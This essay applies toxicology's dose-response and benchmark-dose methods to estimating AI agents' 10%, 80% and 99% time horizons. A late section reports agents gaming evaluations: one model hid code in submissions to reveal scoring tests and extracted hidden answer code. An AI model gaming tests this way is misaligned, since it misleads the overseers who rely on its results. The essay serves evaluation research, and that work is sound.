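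Even the ED01 study's 1% risk is a million times the risk Mantel and Bryan wanted to estimate. *Estimating 'safe' levels, a hazardous undertaking* called such "mega-mouse" experiments futile at very low doses. Weil (1972) thought statistical extrapolation was unreliable much closer to the data, and illustrated how inaccurate it could be even from the LD50 to the LD35. Weil preferred to divide the lowest dose with an observed effect by a large safety factor, such as 5,000 for cancer.

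As a compromise, regulators use the fitted curve only down to a "point of departure" near the lowest informative doses. Gold, Gaylor and Slone's *Comparison of cancer risk estimates based on a variety of risk assessment methodologies* describes this point as generally a benchmark dose, the lower confidence limit on the dose that causes 10% extra cancer risk. Below it, regulators draw a straight line to zero, or apply safety factors if they have good evidence that the response is not linear. They can use the line without believing it is true. In the trout experiment, the line gave safe doses 500 to 1,500 times lower than the fitted curves did.

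An evaluator could copy the first half of this compromise but not the second. Drawing a straight line to zero protects people from carcinogens, but it would make an agent look too reliable on shorter tasks, because halving a task's length cuts the agent's failure rate by much less than half. If an agent fails 20% of 70-minute tasks, the straight line predicts a 1% failure rate at three and a half minutes. The logit curve predicts that rate at 19 seconds, and the Weibull curve at 7 seconds.

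### An agent's half-life

If evaluators knew how agents fail, they might be able to choose between the curves without observing the tails. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, offered the simplest theory. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a human would need for the task. This would happen if a task were a chain of many small steps, each of which the agent must get right. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope:

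p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so the agent has a 25% chance of finishing a task of length 2h.

This is the one-hit model with failure in place of a tumour. It has only one adjustable number, so the half-life fixes every other horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the half-life, and the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of it. METR measured a ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The model fits Opus 4.6 poorly. A half-life of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR's figure is 70 minutes. It would also give a 99% horizon of ten minutes and a 10% horizon of 40 hours, both far from the figures in the three-curve table.

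The difference would affect forecasts. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With the logit curve from the 12-hour example, the delay is six and a half years.

Hamilton (2026) tested the theory by fitting Weibull curves to METR's data. The constant-hazard curve is a Weibull curve with κ equal to 1. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed becomes less likely to fail in the next minute. Hamilton estimated a κ below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones, and a κ of about 0.37 for the humans who attempted METR's tasks. The human estimate suggests that people who get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, perhaps because they are better than the models at correcting their mistakes. More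 capable models had a lower overall risk of failure, but κ showed no clear trend with capability.

In February 2026, Ord dropped his earlier assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because these results showed κ significantly below 1 for every model. Agents would therefore do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

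Hamilton's fits did not settle which curve to use, because the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven. The two had also performed about equally well in Barry's comparison for METR. In Hamilton's fits, they give nearly the same horizons between 20% and 80% success, but the Weibull horizons are 10 to 100 times shorter at very high success rates. Ord puts the gap at a factor of 20 for the 99% horizon. In the 12-hour example it is less than three, presumably because both curves there must pass through the same 80% point. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible curve before looking at the data, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

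### Why the success curve does not reveal how agents fail

The inference from a κ below 1 to a falling risk has a flaw that Ord had already raised in a 2025 footnote. METR compares short tasks with long ones, which are different tasks, so it never observes the risk changing during a single task.

Suppose an agent's hazard is constant during every task, but half the tasks of any length are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The agent passes 73% of one-hour tasks and 58% of two-hour tasks, a relative drop of about 20%. It passes 35.6% of eight-hour tasks and 34.0% of nine-hour tasks, a relative drop of less than 5%. The hazard appears to fall with time, although it never changes during a task, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones.

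Let k be the shape of the hazard within a task, so that the risk of failure falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Zhao proved that if tasks can differ in difficulty in any way, as long as the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, a logit success curve with slope β is compatible with every k from β upwards. With a slope of 0.6, the risk within each task could fall, stay constant or rise and produce exactly the same success curve, so measuring the curve more precisely would not show which is happening. Similarly, a Weibull fit with a κ of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6.

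### What a second run adds

Running each task more than once provides some of the missing information. If an agent has a certain cumulative risk of failing a task, two independent runs have twice that risk of at least one failure. One run at a longer task of the same kind can also have twice the risk, and k determines how much longer that task must be. Under Zhao's model, the chance that two runs at a task of length t both succeed equals the success rate of a single run at length

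2^(1/k) × t

The table applies this to 12-hour tasks for an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6.

| Risk within a task | k | Equivalent length for one run | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.6 | 38 hours | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 24 hours | 40% |
| Rising | 2 | 17 hours | 45% |

The more the runs agree, the larger k must be. If the agent always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest, both runs would succeed 50% of the time. Agreement between runs is therefore useful evidence about k, even though it means that repeating runs barely helps locate the horizon.

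But this evidence concerns what happens during a task only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be as a task of their own. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. If a two-hour task is harder than a one-hour task from the first minute, the estimated k mixes that extra difficulty with any change in risk during the task. Researchers usually can't detect this problem from data that record only whether the agent finished, because whenever each task's success rate falls with length, a single survival curve can pass through all the rates, and a model that obeys the prefix assumption fits perfectly.

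### The same steps inside a longer task

To test the prefix assumption, an evaluator has to give an agent the same steps in a short task and a long one, and check its work at the same point in both. Zhao did this with chains of simple arithmetic. The model receives a starting value and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies the previous result by a number from one list and adds a number from the other. The first 24 steps of a 48-step chain are identical to the 24-step chain, so if the assumption holds, accuracy on those steps should be the same in both.

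Zhao ran four experiments, fixing the designs and main analyses in advance but not registering them externally. Each experiment used 100 new chains and eight runs per chain at each length. The first three used the open model Qwen3-8B, and the fourth used gpt-oss-20b with chains of 48 and 96 steps. In the first experiment, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the chain ended there, compared with 573 when it continued to step 48, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. The drops were 14.0 and 12.8 points in the second experiment, which tried two sampling settings, 9.5 points in the third, and 31.5 points in the fourth.

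Longer input lists explained most of the drop in accuracy on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far less text than researchers usually use to study such declines. On gpt-oss-20b, asking for more steps lowered accuracy even when the lists stayed the same, but that comparison also removed an instruction from the prompt. Some of the 96-step runs gave no readable answer, but counting all of them as correct on the first 48 steps would still leave a drop of at least 22.8 points.

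These results contradict the prefix assumption for two models on one kind of artificial task, but the assumption may still hold for METR's tasks, which involve tools, files and many ways to recover from mistakes. A longer software task might come with a larger codebase, which would make even its first steps harder, or it might begin just like a short one.

The experiments also provide evidence of a rising risk that does not depend on the prefix assumption. In each experiment, the risk for some chains was higher in the second half of the longer version than in the first half. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the model's error rate returned to the level of a short chain.

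### What METR's repeated runs suggest

Zhao also applied the two-run method to METR's published runs, concentrating on agents with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes. In the main analysis, the 95% interval for k lay entirely above 1 for all five such agents in the original suite and for nine of the ten in Time Horizon 1.1. For Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 1.9 (interval 1.1 to 3.4). A Weibull curve through Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons has a κ of about 0.5, which on the earlier reading meant that risk falls steeply. No interval for k lay entirely below 1 in any of the analyses that Zhao counted as formal evidence.

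The evidence that risk rises is weaker than the evidence against inferring that it falls. Extra agreement among runs from the same batch would inflate k. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, the intervals for k stayed above 1 for all five agents in the original suite, but for only three of the five agents with enough data in the newer suite. With only human-timed tasks, the intervals stayed above 1 for three of five agents in the original suite and none of ten in the newer one. Zhao reports that an anonymous paper under review independently reached a similar conclusion from METR's repeated runs.

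All these estimates describe a risk that changes during a task only if the prefix assumption holds. Without it, a k of 1.9 could mean that longer tasks are harder from the start. METR could tell the two explanations apart by giving agents short and long versions of tasks with the same beginning, and recording whether they are still on course at fixed checkpoints.

### What can be said about 99% and 10%

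Even a proven constant hazard would not be enough to predict the tails of the curve, because they also depend on how much tasks vary in difficulty. In the example with hard and easy tasks, the agent's 50% horizon is about three hours. Treating that as a half-life gives a 99% horizon of 2.6 minutes and a 10% horizon of ten hours, but the true figures are 1.6 minutes and 37 hours. On very short tasks, 94% of the failures come from the hard kind, and on very long ones practically all the successes come from the easy kind. To predict the tails, a theory of how agents fail would also need to describe which tasks people give them.

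An evaluator can test a 99% horizon directly, without assuming a curve. By Mantel and Bryan's arithmetic, an agent that passes about 460 independent tasks of one length without a failure has a success rate of at least 99% at that length, with 99% assurance. This is feasible for tasks of a minute or less, although they would have to resemble the short jobs that people want done. Without such tasks, an evaluator could extrapolate with a deliberately shallow slope. Starting from the 80% horizon of 70 minutes and assuming only 0.5 probits per tenfold change in length puts the 99% horizon at about 4.5 seconds. This is a lower bound only if the true average slope is no shallower, the background failure rate is well below 1% and the 80% horizon is accurate.

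Counting is much harder for a 10% horizon, because the tasks would take people weeks or months. In the 12-hour example, all three fitted curves put success on 30-hour tasks at 34% or more, so the 10% horizon is almost certainly longer than 30 hours if those fits are close to right. The estimate depends on the assumed curve. The fitted curves give 140 to 480 hours, and a probit slope of 0.5 beyond 30 hours gives about 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The much longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 could narrow that range, to the extent that their estimated lengths are accurate.

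## Which quantile and which bound a safety decision needs

The 99% and 10% horizons are hard to estimate, but many safety decisions depend on them. A company that wants to let an agent run its payroll unsupervised needs a high-success horizon, while a government that wants to know whether the agent could break into a power company's network needs a low-success one.

The company should act on the lower confidence limit of the agent's 99% horizon, because if the true horizon is shorter than the estimate, the company will suffer failures it did not expect. The government should act on the upper limit of the 10% horizon, because if the true horizon is longer than the estimate, the agent can sometimes do things the government thought were beyond it.

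### Ten attempts at 10%

An event that is rare in one attempt can be likely over many. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each of n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Even at 5% per attempt, the chance is 40%. The same arithmetic applies to failures, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent jobs.

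But repeated runs of the same task are far from independent. The table shows how correlation changes the result when the average success rate is 10%, using the beta-binomial distribution, which toxicologists use for data on litters.

| Correlation between attempts | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 61% |
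| 0.7 | 19% | 26% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

A correlation of about 0.7 fits GPT-5's repeated runs on tasks near its horizon. At that correlation, ten attempts are not much more dangerous than one, because the agent fails most of the tasks on almost every attempt and solves a few on almost every attempt.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because the 19% is an average over tasks. For the operator of a particular network, the chance of a break-in is probably close to zero or close to one, and an evaluator usually can't tell which. An attacker who is willing to break into any network can also try ten different ones, and those attempts should be closer to independent than ten attempts at the same network.

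Some dangers arise only if an agent succeeds often. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered whether agents might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It argued that this would require automating engineering almost fully, because reviewing and correcting code takes people more than a tenth of the time that writing it does. An agent that succeeds once in ten attempts would not be enough, so to rule out this danger, an evaluator needs an upper bound on the horizon at a high success rate.

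The success rate and the direction of the bound are therefore separate choices. The success rate depends on how often the agent must succeed for the benefit or harm to follow, and the direction of the bound depends on whether overestimating or underestimating the task length would be worse.

| Decision | Horizon | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave an agent unsupervised on work people rely on | 95% or 99% | Lower |
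| Rule out an occasional success at something dangerous | 5% or 10% | Upper |
| Rule out an agent reliable enough to automate research | 80% or more | Upper |

### The benchmark dose

Toxicologists don't use the LD50 to set limits on what people may eat or breathe. For decades they started from the highest tested dose at which the animals showed no statistically significant effect. This practice rewarded weak experiments, because a study with few animals could miss an effect that a larger one would have found, so its "no-effect" dose tended to be higher.

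Kenny Crump proposed the benchmark dose in 1984. A toxicologist fits a dose-response curve, chooses a small response, such as 10% of animals affected beyond the background rate, and reports the lower confidence limit on the dose that causes it. Toxicologists now call the estimated dose the benchmark dose and its lower limit the BMDL. A small experiment gives a wide confidence interval and a low BMDL, so a manufacturer who wants a higher permitted dose has a reason to pay for more animals.

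The US Environmental Protection Agency normally uses a 10% response for yes-or-no outcomes and a one-sided 95% limit. If several curves fit adequately but give very different limits, the agency favours the lowest limit. The European Food Safety Authority, in its 2022 guidance, prefers to average the curves, giving more weight to those that the data support better.

Much of this also applies to agents. An evaluator can choose a success rate to suit the decision, report a one-sided limit and average over several curves. A suite with few informative tasks would then give a less favourable limit, whether upper or lower. A developer that wanted to show its agent was safe would have to pay for more tasks, as the manufacturer pays for more animals.

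The definition of the response needs a change, however. Toxicologists measure extra risk, which is

(P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

where P(d) is the share of animals affected at dose d. This is Abbott's correction again. It suits regulators, who can't prevent background cases by restricting the chemical. But a company suffers from an agent's background failures as much as from any others, so a high-success horizon should use the total failure rate, after the evaluator has removed any broken tasks.

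The next table applies the method to the agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon and a 70-minute 80% horizon. Its one-sided 95% limits assume the precision of the earlier Fieller example with a standard error of 0.08 for the slope, and the same relative error in the slopes of the other curves. The last row gives the three curves equal weight.

| Curve | 95% horizon | Lower limit | 10% horizon | Upper limit |
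|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5.1 minutes | 70 seconds | 480 hours | 8,000 hours |
| Probit | 7.6 minutes | 2 minutes | 420 hours | 6,500 hours |
| Weibull | 3.4 minutes | 40 seconds | 140 hours | 1,400 hours |
| Average | 5.2 minutes | 1 minute | 280 hours | 5,000 hours |

The Weibull curve gives the shortest horizon at both ends. That makes it the most cautious choice for the company but the least cautious for the government, so an evaluator can't use one conservative curve for every decision.

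Averaging accounts only for disagreement among the three curves, which could all be wrong in the same way. The 5,000-hour limit is also more than 160 times longer than the longest task in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite. Where a limit comes almost entirely from extrapolation, or the Fieller interval has no upper end, the report should give the limit as "not bounded by these data" instead of a number.

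### Testing at the threshold

An evaluator who already knows which task length matters can test many tasks of that length instead of fitting a curve, and apply Mantel and Bryan's arithmetic to the results. At 95% confidence, rather than the 99% they used, succeeding on all n tasks shows that the success rate is above p if pⁿ is 5% or less. Similarly, failing all n tasks shows that the success rate is below p if (1 − p)ⁿ is 5% or less.

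| Claim about success | Required record | Tasks needed | Tasks needed with one exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 99% | All pass | 299 | 473 |
| Above 95% | All pass | 59 | 93 |
| Above 80% | All pass | 14 | 22 |
| Below 10% | All fail | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | All fail | 59 | 93 |

The evaluator must choose the length and the number of permitted exceptions before seeing the results. The tasks must also be independent. Running 50 tasks six times each gives 300 runs, but if runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.7, they carry only as much information as about 67 independent runs. A perfect record would then support a claim of roughly 95% success, not 99%.

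These tests fail many agents that meet the required success rate. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tasks in a row. An agent with a true rate of 90% has only a 23% chance of passing 14 in a row, even though the required rate is 80%. Allowing some failures helps, but each allowed failure increases the number of tasks needed.

*How to game the METR plot* criticized the 14 tasks of one to four hours as too few. Success on all 14 is just enough to show a success rate of 80%. With one failure, the tasks would support a rate of only about 70%.

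Showing that an agent nearly always fails requires longer tasks and therefore much more work. If the dangerous project would take a person 40 hours, 59 tasks of that length represent 2,360 hours of human work, more than a year for one person. Existing tests are far smaller. In the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave the model five attempts at each of two projects that it estimated would take a programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells the user when and where to stargaze, and a text-based adventure game. All ten attempts failed. Ten independent failures would show a success rate below 26%, but because there were only two different tasks and the runs were strongly correlated, the result rules out little more than rates above 78%.

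### Whether to report the median

METR leaves out 99% horizons mainly because they are hard to measure, but it also expects them to grow at a similar rate to the horizons it does publish. As evidence, Ord reports the original paper's finding that 80% horizons doubled every 213 days and 50% horizons every 212.

If that continues, the median is the best measure of the trend, because evaluators can estimate it most precisely and the other horizons grow in proportion to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, or two doublings shorter. Ord points out that, at seven months per doubling, an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that agents from 14 months earlier completed half the time.

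But the 50% and 80% horizons grow in proportion only if the slope stays the same, and METR's fits for later agents cast some doubt on that. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose about twelvefold, from 59 minutes to 12 hours, while the 80% horizon rose less than fivefold, from 15 minutes to 70 minutes. Some of the difference is probably noise, since a shared slope predicted results on new tasks better than separate slopes did. Still, applying the 50% horizon's growth to the 80% horizon would have given an estimate of about three hours instead of 70 minutes.

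*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found a larger gap between capability and reliability. It evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and concluded that 24 months of rapid capability gains had brought only small improvements in reliability. More accurate models still gave inconsistent results across runs, did worse when a prompt was reworded, and often predicted their own success poorly. These results show that a rising median is poor evidence that an agent has become dependable, although they cover more than success rates and so don't show that the 99% horizon has stalled.

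A handful of results can also move a high-success horizon a long way if it falls in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. In the 12-hour example, the 95% horizon is about five minutes, which is inside that stretch.

For a company that knows how long its jobs are, the success rate at that length is more useful than a horizon because the company can apply it directly, and more stable because it doesn't depend on the far end of any curve. In the example, the agent succeeds on 77% of 90-minute tasks, with a one-sided lower limit of 71%.

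### How METR has used bounds

METR has used an upper bound in its risk assessments, although on the 50% horizon. It estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. To project how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months, METR resampled its data many times, and each time estimated both the model's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's horizons. The projections allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had had an equally capable model 60 days before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes.

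METR thought most reasonable ways of making the projection would stay below 20 hours. It judged even 20 hours too low to enable the catastrophes it was considering, which were a tenfold acceleration of AI research and agents that acquire resources and keep running outside human control. METR considered 20 hours a tolerable level, not the level at which it would become concerned.

A 50% horizon of 20 hours would be alarming if one success were enough to cause the harm, because two independent attempts at a 20-hour task would have a 75% chance of at least one success. However, METR's argument depends on both dangers requiring reliability. METR expected the 80% horizon to be around four times shorter than the 50% horizon, and thought it unlikely that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% horizon above two hours. The two-hour figure fits METR's argument better than the 20-hour figure because it is an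 upper limit on a high-success horizon.

METR also treated the results on its tasks as a rough upper limit on real ability, because agents usually do worse in messier settings. For example, agents that solved hour-long programming problems made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. The results are reasonable to use as an upper bound, but a company that relied on them as a lower bound would probably expect too much of the agent.

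As agents improved, the upper bounds became harder to set. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The confidence interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the 16 hours is not its lower limit. Someone worried about dangerous successes would need an upper limit on the horizon at a lower success rate, which would be well above 55 hours.

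In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish a bound and said it would need more hard tasks. Even if the model had failed all 38 tasks, and the tasks were independent, this would have shown only that its success rate was below about 8%.

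METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It relied on the general trend, the model's occasional misreading of subtle instructions, its poor choices on an open-ended research task, and some information from Anthropic. This expert judgement may well be correct, but it has no stated error rate. METR's November summary of Claude Mythos 5.2 was similar. METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mostly because of its performance on one task and information from Anthropic.

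### When cheating decides the result

An evaluator also has to decide what counts as a success. Until recently, this choice made a modest difference to the estimated horizon. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reviewers confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs. Scoring those runs as failures instead of successes lowered the 50% horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

The choice determined the answer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

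| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Score as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Score as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The estimates differ so much because a strong agent's horizon depends largely on its failures on a few long tasks.

Discarding the runs probably makes the horizon too long. An agent is presumably more likely to cheat on a task that it can't solve honestly, so discarding those runs would disproportionately remove failures. A toxicologist, by contrast, can exclude a rat that died from an injury during an injection, because the accident has nothing to do with the poison. Discarding the runs also left METR without any data for several informative long tasks.

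Whether cheating should count as success or failure depends on the decision. For a company that relies on the work, a faked result is at least as bad as an obvious failure, so cheating should count as failure. For an upper bound on dangerous ability, counting it as success is safer, because an agent that finds a way around a test might also find a way around a real obstacle. The resulting figure may be much too high, since some exploits work only inside the test. An evaluator could narrow the range by fixing the flaw and running the task again. Until then, the suite does not provide an upper bound for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

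### Success rates on OpenAI's own work

OpenAI has published a rare check on whether results from test tasks carry over to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks that its staff delegate to them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rates without human intervention were:

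| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logit curve fitted to the October figures, with each figure placed at the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale, has a slope of about 0.66, close to the 0.6 in METR's results for Opus 4.6. Its 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours, roughly a fifth of METR's 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October.

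A difference in context could explain the whole gap, so METR's tasks aren't necessarily too easy. METR's task lengths are for newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the project, a two-hour task there might take one of METR's contractors ten hours or more.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a much harsher conclusion from OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, METR's trend implies horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam infers the trend-implied horizons from the models' scores on a broader index of capabilities, so the comparison tests an extrapolation, not METR's own measurements.

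The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, an objection that Naam's essay addresses. If 15% of the tasks that researchers delegate are impossible and the slope is 0.66, the 80% horizon becomes about eight times shorter, but the 50% horizon only about 1.7 times shorter. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but researchers often can't know in advance that an idea will fail. The estimate should include impossible tasks when a company is deciding how much to rely on agents, but not when the goal is to measure what an agent can do.

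OpenAI's figures also show why the success rate matters when measuring growth. Curves through the two pairs of results imply the following horizons:

| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 10% | 8 hours | 61 hours | 8 times |

These numbers are rough because each curve has only two points, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data. In the underlying data, the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks (by a factor of 3.6) than on the shorter ones (2.9). Progress over the seven months would have looked small to someone who wanted dependable help but large to someone worried about occasional success on a week-long project.

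Not all of this is a change in ability. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Success rates also vary with the type of work, and EconoTimes gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. A company that needs agents to write serving code should ignore the average.

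The definition of success is also strict. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks on which OpenAI's agents spent four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An agent's horizon is therefore quite different when it works alone than when it gets occasional help, and only the horizon without help is relevant to unsupervised use. A criminal who uses an agent to attack a network can step in when the agent gets stuck, so an upper bound for that danger should count tasks completed with help as successes.

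### An example report

The table below shows what an evaluator could publish next to the median. The agent is hypothetical, with the 12-hour 50% horizon and the precision used above. The horizons come from averaging the logit, probit and Weibull curves with equal weights. The task counts, task results and cheating figures are invented.

| | Unsupervised work | Occasional dangerous success | Reliable automation of research |
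|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 95% | 10% | 80% |
| Direction of limit | Lower | Upper | Upper |
| Estimate | 5 minutes | Longer than 8 hours | 70 minutes |
| One-sided 95% limit | 1 minute | Not bounded by these data | 2 hours, or 2.5 if cheating counts as success |
| Independent tasks near the threshold | 40 of 2 to 10 minutes | 31 of 8 to 30 hours, none longer | 24 of 30 minutes to 2.5 hours |
| Result on those tasks | 38 passed | 14 passed | 19 passed |
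| What they show without a curve | Success above 85% | 10% horizon above 8 hours | Success below 91% |
| Cheating | None found on these tasks | 9 runs, scored as success | 9 runs, scored both ways |

The evaluator counts one run per task in the results near each threshold, so that repeated runs do not inflate the evidence.

The third column has the most useful limit. All three curves put the upper limit on the 80% horizon at about two hours, because the suite has tasks both shorter and longer than that. The first column is weaker, since two failures in 40 tasks can't confirm 95% success without relying on the curves. A company that needed that confirmation could pay for more five-minute tasks, which are cheap.

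In the middle column, the fitted curves would have given an upper limit of about 5,000 hours. Printing it would suggest that the evaluator had learned something about projects lasting more than two years, when the longest task took 30 hours. The agent passed 14 of the 31 longest tasks, so its 10% horizon must be longer than eight hours, but the results don't set an upper limit on it. A developer could not use this evaluation to argue that a 200-hour attack was beyond the agent. The developer would need either tasks of about that length on which the agent almost always failed, or safeguards that would work even if the agent could carry out the attack.
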